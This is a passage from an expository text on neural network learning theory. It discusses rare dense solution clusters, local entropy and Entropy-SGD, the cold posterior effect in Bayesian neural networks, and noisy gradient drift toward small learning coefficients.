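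Nguyen and Barbier then trained students with Adam on data from a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. The error of students with about $k_c$ hidden units fell at the Bayes-optimal rates, apart from a small gap that Nguyen and Barbier trace to the weakest features. The gap may arise because the solutions are hard to find or because of the training procedure. Students much wider than $k_c$ overfitted. With two examples per teacher weight, a student smaller than the teacher did better than one the same size as the teacher.

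This is encouraging but limited evidence that training is near-optimal. Two errors can fall at the same rate while one stays twice as high. The trained student also had to have the right width, whereas the Bayesian student needed no adjustment to its size. The wide student in the previous experiment did better than the narrow one, so the best width depends on the task. Nguyen and Barbier also started their HMC runs with the learnable features set to the teacher's, so their simulations confirm the Bayes-optimal error but do not show that a sampler could find those features itself.

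### Rare clusters of solutions

The *binary perceptron* gives a clearer example of training that ends away from most of the posterior. It has $N$ weights, each either +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs and labels are random, solutions that classify every example correctly exist up to about 0.833 examples per weight. *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima* (Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina, 2019) reviews what is known about where these solutions lie.

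The vast majority of solutions are isolated, so getting from one to another requires changing a fixed fraction of all the weights. Isolated solutions are very hard to find, and random walks that would visit every solution with equal frequency tend to get stuck at weight settings that make errors. Yet some simple algorithms solve the problem efficiently, and the solutions they find have many other solutions nearby.

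Physicists explained this by measuring the *local entropy* of a solution,

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\big(\text{number of solutions that differ from it in } DN \text{ weights}\big),$$

where $D$ is a chosen distance. With 1,000 weights and $D = 0.01$, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ ways to change ten weights. Around an isolated solution, none of them gives another solution. But the calculations also revealed extremely dense clusters, in which the number of nearby solutions grows exponentially with $N$. These clusters are too rare to affect a calculation of what a typical solution looks like, so earlier work had missed them.

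This is an extreme form of the basin-counting problem from the derivation of the free energy. Suppose there are $e^{300}$ isolated solutions and one cluster of $e^{100}$ solutions. With a flat prior and no label noise, the cluster is $e^{100}$ times as probable as any single isolated solution, so the 2018 formula, which compares basins one at a time, favours the cluster. But a sample from the posterior would land in the cluster with probability only about $e^{-200}$. The algorithms that work find such clusters, so their behaviour matches the 2018 formula rather than the full posterior.

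Baldassi and colleagues showed that wide, rare regions of solutions also exist in two-layer networks with continuous weights. They fixed the size of each hidden unit's weights so that rescaling could not affect the result. The weights that minimised the usual classification loss overlapped with these regions, even though the regions were defined by counting mistakes. SGD on that loss also reached them when the size of the weights changed slowly during training. The *parity machine*, whose output depends on whether an even or odd number of hidden units are active, has no such regions.

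The theory uses random labels, for which no rule can predict new examples. The claim that solutions in dense regions predict better therefore rests on experiments with real data, in which Baldassi and colleagues found that the volume around a solution correlated with how well it generalised. As with basin width, some other property could explain the correlation. The difference between typical and trained solutions may still help explain why networks with random ±1 weights predicted worse than gradient-trained ones in experiments by Pakman and colleagues.

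In 2016, Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues turned local entropy into a training method called *Entropy-SGD*. It replaces the loss $L(\theta)$ with

$$-\ln\int e^{-L(\theta')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2}\,d\theta',$$

which is low when many points near $\theta$ have a low loss. The gradient of this expression is $\gamma(\theta-\langle\theta'\rangle)$, where $\langle\theta'\rangle$ is the average position of a noisy walk that stays close to $\theta$. Each step therefore moves the parameters towards the centre of the good region around them. Entropy-SGD performed about as well as standard methods on image and text tasks. Baldassi and colleagues found that algorithms designed to search for wide regions reached solutions with more Hessian eigenvalues near zero than plain SGD did, so SGD's own preference for such regions is not as strong as it could be.

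### Cold posteriors

So far we have assumed that the posterior is a good target. In many experiments with neural networks, it is not the distribution that predicts best. We can sharpen or flatten a posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(\theta\mid\text{data}) \propto \big[p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the single best penalised fit, which is roughly what SGD with weight decay is meant to find. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior could predict worse than plain SGD. They also found that posteriors with $T$ below 1 predicted better than the ordinary one, a result known as the *cold posterior effect*.

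Cooling changes the balance between fit and width. Repeating the free-energy derivation with the cooled posterior gives

$$F_T = u+\frac{h-Ts}{\alpha},$$

so the temperature multiplies only the entropy. In the earlier example with ten examples per parameter, basin A had a training error of 0.10 and an entropy of −1, and basin B had 0.15 and 0. At $T = 1$, the free energies are 0.20 and 0.15, which favours the wide basin. At $T = 0.1$ they are 0.11 and 0.15, which favours the narrow one that fits better. The basins tie at $T = 0.5$. If cold posteriors predict better, the weight of $1/\alpha$ that the 2018 theory gives to width may be too large. This is only a possible reading, because most practical methods explore the surroundings of one solution and do not compare distant basins. For them, cooling mainly keeps the samples closer to the bottom of the basin.

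If the model and prior were right and the calculation exact, $T = 1$ would be best on average. To explain the effect, researchers therefore look for a mistake in the model, the prior or the calculation.

The likelihood may be wrong because data sets are curated. In 2021, Laurence Aitchison argued that if a data set keeps only images that several people labelled the same way, each label provides more evidence than the model assumes. If ten people independently chose the same label, each with probability $p$, the right likelihood is $p^{10}$ rather than $p$, which is equivalent to cooling it to $T = 0.1$.

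Data augmentation may act similarly, since a network learns from many altered copies of an image while the formula counts them as one example. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation was largely responsible for the cold posterior effect in their experiments. But Seth Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even with a proper Bayesian treatment of augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation.

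The prior may also be unsuitable, because the usual bell-curve prior on each weight can imply odd beliefs about the functions the network computes. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that priors better matched to the architecture improved predictions and changed the strength of the effect.

A wrong model is not enough to produce the effect, though. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proved that it appears only if the posterior *underfits*, meaning that it spreads over parameters that fit the data too loosely. The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different model and prior. In regression, raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian likelihood with variance $T\sigma^2$, and the prior strength $\kappa$ becomes $\kappa/T$. A cold posterior with $T = 0.1$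 is therefore the exact posterior for someone who believes that the labels have a tenth of the noise variance and that the weights are more tightly concentrated around zero. Tuning the temperature then amounts to choosing better assumptions, so the success of cold posteriors is no argument against Bayesian inference in general, but it does make the posterior under the default assumptions a doubtful standard for judging SGD.

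The remaining possible explanation is the approximation. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on images of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation.

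| Method | How it represents the posterior | Effect of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | A separate bell curve for each weight | Clear improvement |
| Laplace approximation | A bell curve around one trained network | Varied with the data set and the measure of performance |
| Particles kept apart in weight space | Several networks trained together, with a force that keeps their weights different | Little change |
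| Particles kept apart in function space | The same, but the force keeps their predictions different | Slight improvement |

The choice of prior family made little difference within any method. The mean-field methods predicted worst even at their best temperatures, while the particle methods often matched or beat ordinary SGD. Cheng and colleagues cite a possible explanation from another 2026 result, that mean-field methods can exaggerate the uncertainty of predictions and that cooling partly corrects this.

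Much of the cold posterior effect in practice may therefore come from crude approximations. The study doesn't settle this, because even the particle methods are approximate and the settings of each prior were fixed in advance. Cheng and colleagues also tuned the methods for accuracy, which may have made their uncertainty estimates worse. In any case, the best-performing methods average several trained networks, while ordinary SGD returns only one.

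### Does training move towards small learning coefficients?

Singular learning theory predicts that, among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates where the learning coefficient $\Lambda$ is smallest as the data grow. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, not gradient training. There is growing experimental evidence that gradient training also moves to regions with smaller $\Lambda$ at a similar loss, and that out-of-sample error improves when it does. Until recently there was little theory to explain this.

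Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in all directions. In continuous time, the parameters follow

$$d\theta = -\beta\,\nabla V(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $V$ is the training loss, with a minimum of zero, and $dB$ is random noise. When $\beta$ is large, the parameters cannot move far from the set where the loss is zero, but they can still drift along it.

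The two-parameter loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ illustrates the result. The loss is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, $\Lambda$ is 1/2 on the axis where $w_1 = 0$ and 1/4 on the axis where $w_2 = 0$. Suppose training starts on the axis where $w_1 = 0$. The loss across this axis is a parabola in $w_1$ with curvature $2w_2^4$, so the valley's width is proportional to $1/w_2^2$ and increases as $w_2$ approaches zero. Random motion across a valley pushes the parameters towards its wider parts. Here the push along the axis is $-2/w_2$, which grows without limit near the origin, so the parameters always reach it.

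The other axis also widens towards the origin, but more slowly, and the push along it is only $-1/(2w_1)$. Parameters that reach the origin can therefore move back out along this second axis. They never return to the first one, so the process ends up on the axis with the smaller $\Lambda$.

For $w_1^2w_2^2$, the loss of the two-weight chain when the true slope is zero, the two axes have the same $\Lambda$. The parameters drift to the origin and stop because the volume of good parameters shrinks slightly more slowly there. Larsson shows that, for a very general class of losses, the parameters likewise move through regions with progressively larger volumes of good parameters, and the pull toward each new region becomes infinitely strong near it.

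If we treat $1/\beta$ as the learning rate, one unit of time corresponds to $\beta^2$ steps, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed. The drift can therefore be very slow in practice.

The result describes a candidate for the limiting motion, but Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to it. The result also requires a loss that equals its Taylor series near every point, which rules out ReLU networks. It concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas singular learning theory defines $\Lambda$ by the expected loss on new data. These two losses can have very different landscapes when there are fewer examples than parameters. For example, when Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic for longer, accuracy on new data rose while the basin in the training landscape shrank.

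The biggest gap is that Larsson's method does not extend directly to noise with the shape of the Hessian, which the 2018 paper relies on. Noise that is equal in all directions keeps the parameters moving after the training loss reaches zero. SGD's noise fades at a perfect fit, so it cannot push an undersampled network any further along the set of minima. A drift towards smaller $\Lambda$ would have to happen before the fit is complete, or rely on label noise that the network cannot fit. No one has yet proved that SGD's own noise produces such a drift in general.
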